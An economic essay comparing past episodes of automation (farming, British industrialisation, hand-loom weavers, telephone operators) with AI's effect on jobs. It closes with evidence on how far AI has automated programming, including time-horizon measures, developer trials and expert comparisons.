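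A more productive sector loses workers to a slower-growing one only if demand for the slower sector's output holds up as its prices rise. Baumol expected retailing and higher education to keep absorbing workers because people went on buying them as they became more expensive. He thought other slow-growing activities would shrink, such as running stately houses, which few people could still afford, and making fine pottery by hand, which had become a luxury with a tiny market. If buyers split their spending between the two sectors in fixed proportions, no workers move, and services make up a shrinking share of the economy's output. Work that is impossible to automate may therefore still provide few jobs.

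Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, turned this into a general rule. Their model depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one good can stand in for another. When it is below one, each good is hard to do without. For any two sectors, i and j, that make only consumer goods:

growth of employment in i − growth of employment in j = (1 − σ) × (productivity growth in j − productivity growth in i)

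If productivity grows by 3 per cent a year in one sector and 1 per cent in the other, and the elasticity of substitution between their goods (σ) is 0.5, employment grows 1 percentage point a year faster in the sector with slower productivity growth than in the other. Workers move towards that sector whenever σ is below one. If the goods substitute easily, so that σ is above one, buyers switch to the good that has become cheaper, and workers move towards the sector with faster productivity growth.

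Baumol feared that as workers moved into sectors with slow productivity growth, the economy's growth would eventually fall close to zero. Ngai and Pissarides agreed that workers move this way, but disagreed about the effect on growth. Their model also includes capital, and under certain assumptions the economy can grow steadily while the labour used to produce consumer goods gathers in the slowest sector.

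The rule poorly fits the American move out of farming, the main episode in the comparison with AI. For most of that move, productivity grew faster in the rest of the economy than in farming, so with σ below one, workers should have moved into farming. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke make this objection to the model. Bessen's figures for individual products show the same problem. Output per hour grew by 2.3 to 2.6 per cent a year in American corn, oats and wheat between the middle and end of the nineteenth century, and by about 3 per cent in cotton textiles and steel. Yet the textile and steel industries were gaining workers while farming's share of workers was falling.

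Ngai and Pissarides leave out Engel's law, the finding that people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer. In their model, the mix of goods people buy depends on prices but not on income. With Engel's law included, workers can leave farming even when its productivity is growing relatively slowly, because growth anywhere in the economy raises incomes and shifts spending towards other things.

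### How much was due to income?

Comin and colleagues estimated the separate effects of prices and incomes. Their main data cover 39 countries after the Second World War, including Ghana, India, South Korea and the United States, with an average of 42 years of data per country. They measured how the ratios of farm workers and service workers to manufacturing workers varied with relative prices and real consumption per person. They gave each country its own fixed baseline, so the estimates come from changes within countries over time.

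Earlier models, such as Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke's, often included a fixed minimum need for food. That minimum matters less as people grow richer, so the income effect fades. Comin and colleagues used a model in which the income effect can persist at any income, and the household surveys support this. The estimates were similar for Americans above and below the median income, and for much poorer households in India.

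For farming compared with manufacturing, income effects account for 98 per cent of the movement the model predicts within countries, and price effects for 2 per cent. For services compared with manufacturing, price effects alone account for 27 per cent and income effects alone for 84 per cent. These shares add up to more than 100 because the two effects are not independent and partly offset each other. If income is instead credited only with what prices leave unexplained, its share is 73 per cent.

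Imas cites a figure of over 75 per cent, which appears in a 2017 draft by Comin and colleagues. Their 2020 manuscript gives over 73 per cent, and the abstract of the published article (2021) says only that income effects account for "the bulk" of the change. More importantly, the figure is a share of the changes that the model predicts within countries, and in services those predictions vary much less than actual employment did. The economist Timo Boppart, using a different model of demand, found that prices and incomes contributed about equally to the growth of American services.

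Prices explain little of the shift out of farming because they changed much less than incomes did. Employment was about equally sensitive to both. The main estimates in the 2020 manuscript imply that halving the price of farm goods relative to manufactured goods would lower the ratio of farm to manufacturing workers by about 26 per cent, and that doubling real consumption would lower it by about 25 per cent. If AI made the output of one sector many times cheaper than everything else, price effects could be far larger than they were in these 39 countries.

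Technology also causes most of the income effect, since people become richer mainly by producing more. Imas's argument relies on this. If AI makes many goods cheap, real incomes rise and people spend more on what richer people want, such as education, entertainment and care. He expects the Baumol effect to add to the shift if those things remain hard to automate. But he thinks spending would move towards them even if productivity grew at the same rate everywhere, provided their income elasticity is high.

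In the past, workers followed spending from goods to services. Duernecker (2022) found this shift in census data by classifying people by occupation rather than employer. Classifying them by employer can exaggerate the shift, because when a factory replaces its own cleaners with a cleaning firm, those jobs are counted in services instead of manufacturing even though the work is the same.

Comin and colleagues, however, assume in their model that labour's share of each sector's income stays fixed, so the ratio of workers in two sectors changes in proportion to the ratio of spending on them. This was a reasonable simplification for the post-war decades, when a country that spent more on hospitals also hired more nurses. It may not hold for a service that AI can largely provide. If spending on such a service doubles while labour's share of its income falls from 60 to 20 per cent, the total paid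 to its workers falls by a third.

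## How did the displaced fare, and where did new work come from?

The farming argument ends with employment and wages recovering. In Britain, the first country to industrialise, wages lagged behind production for decades. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) estimated in *Engels' pause* that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next 60 years, real wages rose by 123 per cent and output per worker by 90 per cent.

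Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in 1845 (not the Ernst Engel of Engel's law). In his figures, real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830, so a boy who started work at 15 in 1800 was 45 before average pay began to rise. Meanwhile, the rate of profit rose from about 10 per cent a year to over 20 per cent. The labour share fell from about 60 per cent of national income to about half, and did not return to its old level until around 1900.

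### Why wages stalled and then rose

In Allen's model, a better production method has the same effect as extra workers. If each worker can do what two did before, the country in effect has twice the workforce and needs more machines, buildings and housing. Extra labour could do little to make up for missing capital at the time. Allen estimates the elasticity of substitution between the two at about 0.2. When technical progress sped up after 1800, capital became the scarce input and its owners took a larger share of income.

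Those profits also paid for the investment that ended the pause. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so Allen relates investment only to the income of owners:

investment as a share of national income = 0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × land-rent share

Investment is 6.7 per cent of national income if profits and rents each make up 20 per cent, and 9.2 per cent if profits rise to 40 per cent and rents fall to 10 per cent. By the middle of the century capital was growing as fast as the effective workforce, and wages began to rise with productivity.

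Allen fitted the model to the income shares of 1770 and 1860, so its accuracy at those dates proves little. But the model also gets the timing of the changes between them roughly right, which he did not build in. When he reran it without population growth, the pause disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip so many additional workers. Other historians blame the low wages on the Napoleonic Wars, bad harvests and tariffs on imported grain. Allen suggests these were incidental, but his model leaves out foreign trade, so it cannot measure how much they mattered.

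If Allen is right, wages recovered because new capital, such as mills and railways, was of little use without workers, so owners had to compete for them. A surge of investment in AI might not raise wages in the same way if the new capital could easily replace workers.

### What workers bought and what they made

Nicholas Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. He calculates that Allen's method gives a 39 per cent rise in output per worker, rather than 46, and newer estimates of national income give almost the same result. The 12 per cent figure for wages is also at the low end. With the cost-of-living index that Allen prefers, wages rose by 18 per cent. Two other recent estimates are 35 and 46.5 per cent, although Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them.

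His main objection is about prices. Suppose a weaver earns 100 pence a week and makes 20 yards of cloth, which sell for 10 pence a yard. A better loom doubles output to 40 yards, the price of cloth halves and the wage stays the same. The employer still takes in 200 pence and pays half to the weaver, so labour's share of income has not changed. Measured in cloth, the wage has doubled from 10 yards to 20. But if the weaver's family spends its money on bread and rent, and those cost as much as before, the family is no better off.

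Economists call the wage measured in what workers make the "product wage", and the wage measured in what they buy the "consumption wage". The consumption wage is the right measure of living standards. To work out labour's share of national income, one has to compare output per worker with the product wage, and Allen did not have the price data to do this. Crafts did, and his series diverge (1770 = 100):

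| Year | Output per worker | Consumption wage | Product wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 167 |

The product wage nearly kept pace with output per worker, so labour's share of national income changed little. Crafts puts that share at 56 per cent in 1800, 59 per cent in 1840 and 60 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen's estimates for the same years are 56, 49 and 44 per cent. In Crafts's figures, profits rose from 17 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but almost all of that gain came from landowners, whose share fell from 22 to 9 per cent.

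Some of the gain from British machines also went to foreign customers, because cotton cloth and other exports became much cheaper. Between 1801 and 1840, the quantity of imports that a given quantity of exports could buy fell by more than two-fifths. Cheaper cloth was of limited help to British workers, who still had to buy food.

Crafts makes the stronger case about labour's share. Allen checked his result using current prices and found a fall from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841, but the check relied on older estimates of national income. Allen's later research, which Crafts cites, used contemporary tables of incomes by social class and put labour's share at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846.

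The revised figures still show living standards rising slowly. By 1840 output per worker was 44 per cent higher than in 1770, but real wages were only 27 per cent higher. Crafts thinks wages rose slowly mostly because productivity did. The population was also growing fast, and he estimates that in a pre-industrial economy such growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820, whereas they rose by 12 per cent. He concludes that this period is not a precedent for a technology that rapidly replaces workers and sharply reduces labour's share of income.

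### The hand-loom weavers

National averages can rise while particular trades collapse. Hand-loom weavers at first prospered from the new cotton-spinning machines. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795. The cheap yarn created more work for weavers, and many of the spinners who had lost their work took up the hand loom, which was easy to learn and fit in a cottage. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that the number of hand-loom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806. They then earned 240 old pence a week, about twice as much as workers in cotton factories.

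By 1820 weavers earned 99 pence, and by 1830 only 75. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income would have bought 281 pounds of provisions around 1800 (an average for flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat), but only 103 pounds by the early 1820s. Weavers also seem to have worked much longer for this money. According to one account, they worked four days a week in the good years before 1800, and six days of 14 to 16 hours by the 1830s.

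The number of hand-loom weavers kept growing as their pay fell, reaching 240,000 in 1820, when factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving. Power looms cannot explain all of the collapse in pay, though Acemoglu and Johnson treat it mainly as a case of automation. In 1813 Britain had 2,400 power looms and 212,000 hand-loom weavers, and a few years earlier the machines had been hardly faster than a hand loom. But average pay across the cotton industry had already started falling, from 200 pence in 1806 to 150 pence in 1815. Weaving was easy to learn, and the influx of newcomers probably caused much of the early fall in pay.

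Machines mattered more from the 1820s. By then, one boy minding two power looms could weave up to 15 times as much as a weaver at home, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms. About 250,000 people still wove by hand in 1834. Crafts puts the number at 43,000 in 1850.

Many workers stayed in the trade even though it paid less than factory work. Some disliked factory discipline and wanted to keep control of their own hours, but most also had no better option. The factories preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control, and no other industry in Lancashire was growing fast enough to take in so many people.

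In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told Parliament that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labor". Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. His earlier opinion was a fair description of what had happened to the spinners, who lost their work to machines and found more in weaving. When machines reached weaving, the weavers could not move into spinning because machines had already taken it over.

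### The telephone operators

The records of the weavers are too poor to follow individuals. Historians know much more about American telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced them with dial telephones and mechanical switches in more than half of the US network. It did so one city at a time, which let Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compare cities that had switched with cities that had not. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dialling in 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939.

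Feigenbaum and Gross studied 2,845 American cities with no more than 100,000 people, comparing how employment changed in the 261 that had switched to mechanical telephone exchanges by 1940 and in those that had not. They concentrated on white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, who did most of the operators' work. After a city switched, the number of these women employed as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent, which eliminated nearly 2 per cent of the group's jobs. Because most operators stayed only a few years, the switch may have closed off a first job to as many as 10 to 15 per cent of young women in the worst-affected age groups.

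To find out what happened to the women who already had these jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross traced them from one census to the next. Women are usually difficult to trace this way because they changed their names when they married, so the researchers used family trees that members of the public had compiled on a genealogy website. They then compared the operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods.

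Ten years later, women whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than they would otherwise have been. The effects were most severe for women over 25, who were about 7 points less likely to have any paid job. Among women of all ages who were still working, the switch raised the chance of being in a lower-paid occupation by about 10 points. A government survey of 78 displaced operators gives some idea of the first year. The telephone company had taken back 18 of them, 33 had found work in other industries, and 27 had neither kind of job. Many of those with new jobs had been unemployed for a time and were earning less than before.

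Women who reached working age after the switch seem to have done much better. Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in their employment rate. More of them worked as secretaries and typists, which paid about as well as operating a switchboard, and more worked as waitresses, which paid less. Overall, their occupations paid about 1 per cent less.

The best estimate of the effect on young women's employment is almost exactly zero, but the usual margin of error runs from a fall of 0.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.9. The switch eliminated operator jobs for about 0.7 per cent of all young women, so the estimate doesn't firmly rule out that none of those jobs was replaced. The growth in secretarial and restaurant work makes that unlikely. However, job losses seem to have outweighed new work in cities dominated by manufacturing and in those that the Great Depression had hit hard.

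### Why speed matters

Nationally, the telephone industry had more operators in 1940 (153,000) than in 1920 (135,000), because the growth in calls partly made up for automation. But the occupation had aged. The young women in Feigenbaum and Gross's main group made up 69 per cent of operators in 1920 and 28 per cent in 1940. Many had left through ordinary turnover, and the company had hired fewer young women to replace them.

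An occupation can shrink in this way without anyone losing a job, provided that it shrinks slowly enough. If careers last 40 years and workers are spread evenly across ages, one in 40, or 2.5 per cent, retires each year. An employer who needs to cut fewer jobs than that can do so by recruiting less. Starting with 1,000 workers, of whom 250 reach retirement within ten years, the results are:

| Fall in jobs each year | Jobs left after 10 years | New recruits | Forced to leave before retirement |
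|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 877 | 127 | 0 |
| 2.2% | 801 | 51 | 0 |
| 5% | 599 | 0 | 151 |
| 10% | 349 | 0 | 401 |

The second row shows how fast farming's share of American workers fell over the long run, about 20 per cent a decade, which is just below the retirement rate. But the total workforce was growing, so the number of farm workers fell more slowly than their share. Olmstead and Rhode's figures for 1910 to 1960 imply a fall of about 1.3 per cent a year (first row). At that pace, farming could have taken on about half as many young people as it lost to retirement. Many farmers left in mid-career because of debt, drought or better offers elsewhere, but the overall decline could have happened without them leaving early.

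Hand-loom weaving shrank by about 10 per cent a year between 1834 and 1850, the rate in the last row. At that rate, two-fifths of the workforce must leave before retirement age within a decade, and many of them will be too old to retrain easily. An occupation with 40-year careers takes at least 40 years to disappear through retirement alone.

People also change jobs by choice, so an occupation can shrink faster without dismissals. Even where AT&T kept manual switchboards, only about a quarter of operators were still in the job ten years later. If programmers change occupation often, software could lose jobs at 5 per cent a year with few dismissals, although the young people who would have entered it would then have to find other work. Voluntary moves only help if other jobs are available, and people change jobs less often when every similar occupation is shrinking at once.

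The calculation is also too optimistic because it counts only jobs. The number of hand-loom weavers grew until 1820, so by this measure nobody had to leave the trade, yet their pay more than halved.

### How automation removes work and new tasks restore it

Whether displaced workers find good jobs depends on how much work the rest of the economy has for them. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose analysis Acemoglu and Johnson summarise, divide technology's effects on the demand for labour into several parts. The displacement effect is the fall in demand when machines take over people's tasks. Lower costs also lead people to buy more, which creates work in other industries and in the tasks that machines have not taken over. The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand when new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

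The first two effects explain how output per worker can rise while wages fall. Wages depend on how much one more worker would add to output, because employers consider this when deciding whether to hire. Automation can reduce that amount even as it raises the average. If a factory replaces 90 of its 100 workers with machines and produces as much as before, output per worker rises tenfold, but an eleventh worker might add almost nothing.

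New tasks matter especially for labour's share of income. Suppose an economy spends equal amounts on each of 100 tasks and people do 60 of them, so labour's share is 60 per cent. Machines then take over 10 of those 60, and the share falls to 50 per cent. If 10 new tasks appear, all done by people, the share recovers only to 60 out of 110, or about 55 per cent. It takes 25 new tasks to bring it back to 60 per cent, because each one also adds to the total. If each new task replaced an old one that machines did, 10 would be enough. Cheaper production could still raise wages, but it would not by itself restore the share.

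Acemoglu and Johnson think that early nineteenth-century Britain displaced many workers but created too few new tasks for them. In their account, new tasks became widespread only after about 1850, as railways and heavy industry needed people for design, repair, maintenance and clerical work. They also stress that workers were badly placed to demand a share of the gains, because fewer than one in ten men could vote before 1832 and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively.

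Crafts dates the new work earlier. Lower-middle-class families rose from 8.6 per cent of all families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846, which he takes as a sign that new tasks were multiplying while the weavers' position worsened. Both accounts could be true, since a merchant's office probably would not have wanted to hire an ageing Lancashire weaver as a clerk.

The telephone study gives some evidence of how reinstatement happens. Dial telephones did not make other businesses much more productive, so cheaper calls can't explain the new jobs. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross infer that employers found new work for young women because so many were now available. They reached this explanation partly by ruling out others, and did not observe employers making the decision.

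### Did 60 per cent of today's jobs not exist in 1940?

The most widely quoted evidence for new work is *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Optimists about AI often cite this figure, as Bank of America's economists did.

The US Census Bureau keeps an index of tens of thousands of job titles, which its staff use to classify people's answers about their work. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions and counted a title as new when it first appeared. "Wind turbine technician" is a recent example. The index is far more detailed than the list of 271 census occupations that Bessen used. Modern census data generally give a worker's occupation rather than the exact title, so the 60 per cent is an estimate.

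A new job title does not always mean a new kind of work. Some new titles describe a speciality within an old occupation, and a technician who repairs wind turbines has a good deal in common with one who repaired generators in 1940. Changing "60 per cent of workers have new job titles" into "60 per cent of jobs did not exist" greatly exaggerates the break with the past.

Total US employment more than tripled between 1940 and 2018, so the 40 per cent of workers in 2018 whose job titles already existed in 1940 outnumbered the entire 1940 workforce. Much of the new work was therefore added to the old rather than replacing it. If the share of workers in 1940 titles fell at a steady rate, it fell by about 1.2 per cent a year, slow enough for young people entering the workforce to account for most of the change.

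A count of job titles cannot show whether displaced workers themselves got the new jobs. The case of the telephone operators suggests that the benefits may go mainly to the next generation.

Autor and colleagues also used patents to distinguish inventions that automate an occupation's work from those that augment it, by making its workers more useful or giving them new things to do. To separate cause from coincidence, they looked at the effects of breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier. They concluded that augmenting inventions create new work and raise the demand for labour, while automating inventions reduce it. This finding supports the optimistic view better than the 60 per cent figure does, because it identifies a mechanism.

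In the 2022 version of the same research, Autor and colleagues also report that automation's negative effect on the demand for labour has grown stronger over the last four decades, while augmentation's positive effect has not. New work still appeared, but it offset less of the loss.

### Waiting for the new economy

New work often arrives decades after the technology that makes it possible, because firms have to reorganise before they can use it well. The usual example is the electric motor. The economic historian Paul David noted in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first public power stations opened. Their share took about another two decades to reach half.

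Many early buyers replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor, which drove the same overhead shafts and belts. The machines still had to stand wherever the shafts ran, and the gains were modest. The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories. This required new buildings and a new way of managing production, and owners had little reason to abandon a steam-powered factory that still made money. American manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

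Steam had been even slower. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Crafts estimates that between 1800 and 1830 steam added only 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker. Its contribution peaked at 0.41 points a year between 1850 and 1870. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places, and more efficient high-pressure engines did not become common until the second half of the nineteenth century.

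AT&T was slow to automate, even though mechanical switching clearly saved labour. According to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), inventors had developed the technology in the 1880s, but the company began to adopt it widely only in the late 1910s, and the whole process took nearly a century.

Delays like these can help workers when firms are slow to install machines, because existing workers have time to retire and young people have time to choose other careers. They can harm workers when the machines arrive quickly but new work comes slowly, because people lose their old jobs before there are enough new ones. AI may need less new equipment than electricity did, since a firm can give its staff a new model over the internet, but reorganising a hospital or a law firm around it could still take many years. In that case, AI could take over existing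 office tasks well before employers work out what else they want people to do.

The hand-loom weavers had roughly this experience. Power looms spread quickly in the 1820s and 1830s. If Acemoglu and Johnson's dates are right, new kinds of work became common only after about 1850, when a weaver who had been 30 in 1820 would have been 60.

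## In what sense could software become a solved problem?

Programming is probably the office work that AI has taken over most thoroughly so far. In May 2026 Boris Cherny, who created and runs Claude Code, said that part of it was solved. Claude Code is an agent that writes, runs and corrects code after a user describes a job in ordinary language. Cherny works for Anthropic, the AI company that sells it, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. But in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* he objected that people take the claim out of context. His full statement was that "coding is solved for the kinds of coding that I do". His own products are new and fairly simple. Customers such as NASA have much larger and more complicated programs, and he said coding is not solved for them yet because the model still makes mistakes.

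Someone who calls software "solved" could be making any of these claims:

1. AI can write code that meets a given specification.
2. AI can turn a need into a working system and keep that system working.
3. Nobody has to be paid for any part of the process.

A firm's payroll specification might require one and a half times the hourly rate for any hours above 40 a week. That rule is easy to write and test, but a working payroll system takes much more work. Someone has to discover that the night staff have a different agreement, move the records out of a twenty-year-old database and update the rules when tax law changes. Even if AI did all of this, the firm might still pay a person to check the results and answer for mistakes.

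### Why software comes early

Automatic testing is probably the main reason that AI learned to program before most other jobs. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In programming, a computer can run tests to check which attempts succeeded, so developers can repeat the process on a very large scale without anyone marking the results. The method is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new direction for research, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

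Tests also help after training. If an agent solves a problem half the time, four independent attempts will include at least one good solution 94 per cent of the time, and tests that catch every failure will identify it. The real figure is lower because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts are not fully independent. Without tests, the customer would have four answers and no way to tell which to keep.

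Models could also learn from the vast amounts of code that programmers have published, often with explanations and a history of corrections. An agent can do the whole job on a computer, with no physical work.

Better programming tools can help build the next ones, whereas tractors did little to help build better tractors. Between August and October 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed some 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times with different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies'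 models. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR's evaluators found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

### Writing code to a specification

The best-known measure of programming ability is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert, however long the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Researchers give a model many tasks and fit a curve relating its success to the length of the task:

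chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula t is the time a human expert needs, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and, for illustration, a β of 0.6, a model would do this well:

| Time a human expert needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 20 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
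| 40 hours | 33% |

This model can do some jobs that would take a person a week, but it fails nearly one in five of the jobs that would take an hour. It may be very useful to a firm that can easily test the results, but other firms may have to check everything.

Horizons have lengthened quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the best model at the end of 2026 would reach 24 hours, but by March that already seemed much too low to Cotra. The 12-hour figure is very imprecise, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable. In November Kinniment, Shetty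 and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements with tasks that would take people far longer, and some that were more open-ended.

Even if the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, AI may not be improving at a steady rate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If so, the recent gains are more impressive than the early ones.

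The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. In January, METR (2026) noted that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software work, partly because of the models' poor vision. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

Ordinary office work may be harder than these tests even when it is all software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough because the companies and METR measured different tasks. But a gap that large is hard to explain by measurement alone, and it suggests that a model's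 score on tidy tasks is a poor guide to how much of a real job someone can hand over to it.

Cherny said in May that Claude Code had written all of its own code for more than six months. At a recent talk to new start-ups, he asked who had AI write 100 per cent of their code, and about half the audience raised their hands. But METR reported in February that Claude Code wrote only about 4 per cent of the changes recorded on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Counting other AI tools would raise this figure, and it has probably grown since.

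The claim that AI can write the code is now close to true for well-specified, testable work that would take a person up to about a day. It is weaker for large old programs, where part of the specification is implicit in the code.

### From code to a working system

Cherny estimates that typing code used to take perhaps half his day. He spent the other half talking to users, planning, debugging and working out how things fitted together. If AI did all the typing instantly and nothing else changed, he could do at most twice as much work. A programmer who spent only a quarter of the day typing code could do at most a third more. Larger gains require AI to help with the other work too, as it increasingly does with debugging.

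Controlled trials measure the effect on whole tasks. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks could be done with AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 per cent longer. These developers knew their projects well, so AI had less to add.

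METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report the results:

| Group | Effect of AI on time taken | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
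| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither result from the second trial rules out a speed-up of zero. But the researchers think the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

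Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't affect the rest. Using AI for all ten would cut the total time by 25 per cent. If the developer excludes from the trial four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving is only about 8 per cent.

The problem had already arisen in the first trial, where one participant recalled holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI (*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*). Developers could also predict to some extent where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a re-analysis of the second trial, estimated a time saving of 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6 per cent overall.

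People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. The trial that found a slowdown was under way in March 2025, though it covered different people. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers' beliefs had previously differed from what researchers measured.

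The time a person would have needed to write AI-written code also overstates the benefit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that made such estimates for OpenAI's Codex, treats them as an upper limit on the time saved. Without AI, engineers would have built less or built something different. For example, a programmer who now makes ten small tools a week would not have spent two months making them by hand.

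The two trials are good evidence that writing code was not the only obstacle in 2025, but poor evidence about late 2026, because newer tools have surpassed the ones they tested. Such trials are also getting harder to run because fewer programmers will agree to work without AI, which suggests that they find it useful.

### Reviewing and maintaining the result

Software firms still rely on people to review what AI writes. In February, Cherny had not edited a line of code by hand since November, but he still checked the code and did not think anyone could be "totally hands-off" (Munis, *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*, 2026). Katie Wokasch, who runs product engineering at the web company name.com, told LeadDev that experienced engineers review the output, decide what should ship and make sure it works for real users (*Claude Code creator says developers will become builders.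 Do they agree?*, 2026). The software engineer Drew DeVault was more hostile and thought a machine would get the job wrong. His description of engineering as careful planning within a system's constraints is reasonable, but it does not show that AI will stay bad at planning.

Tests can miss the most serious failures. A payroll program could calculate every payment correctly and still let any employee read everyone else's salary. Attackers look for problems that nobody thought to test for. AI can also search for these weaknesses, so more of this work may become automatic. A firm would still need some reason to trust the search, and an AI system checking the code might miss the same problems as the one that wrote it.

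Old systems pose a related difficulty because nobody wrote down the reasons for some of their rules. A rule in a bank's software may look like a mistake but exist because of a contract signed in 1998, and the only person who remembers this may have retired. An agent can read all of the code faster than any new employee, but it cannot find an unrecorded reason unless it asks the right person, and it may not realise that there is anything to ask.

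### Choosing what to build

Critics of Cherny's claim often say that programming depends on judgement and taste, and he agrees. The question is whether AI is also becoming good at these. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When the researchers had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. In November, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

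The most direct evidence on the other side comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which compared AI models with human experts at choosing experiments for eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data. Each researcher, human or AI, described experiments in words, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran them. Each had the same budget of 40 hours on one specialised chip. Both the humans and the models could leave the programming to an agent, which is itself good evidence that AI can write code to a specification.

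Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing the model and the experts needed to reach the same result. If an expert used 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reached with 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. This comparison was quite demanding, because it set the model's average performance against the best of at least two experts. A model run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

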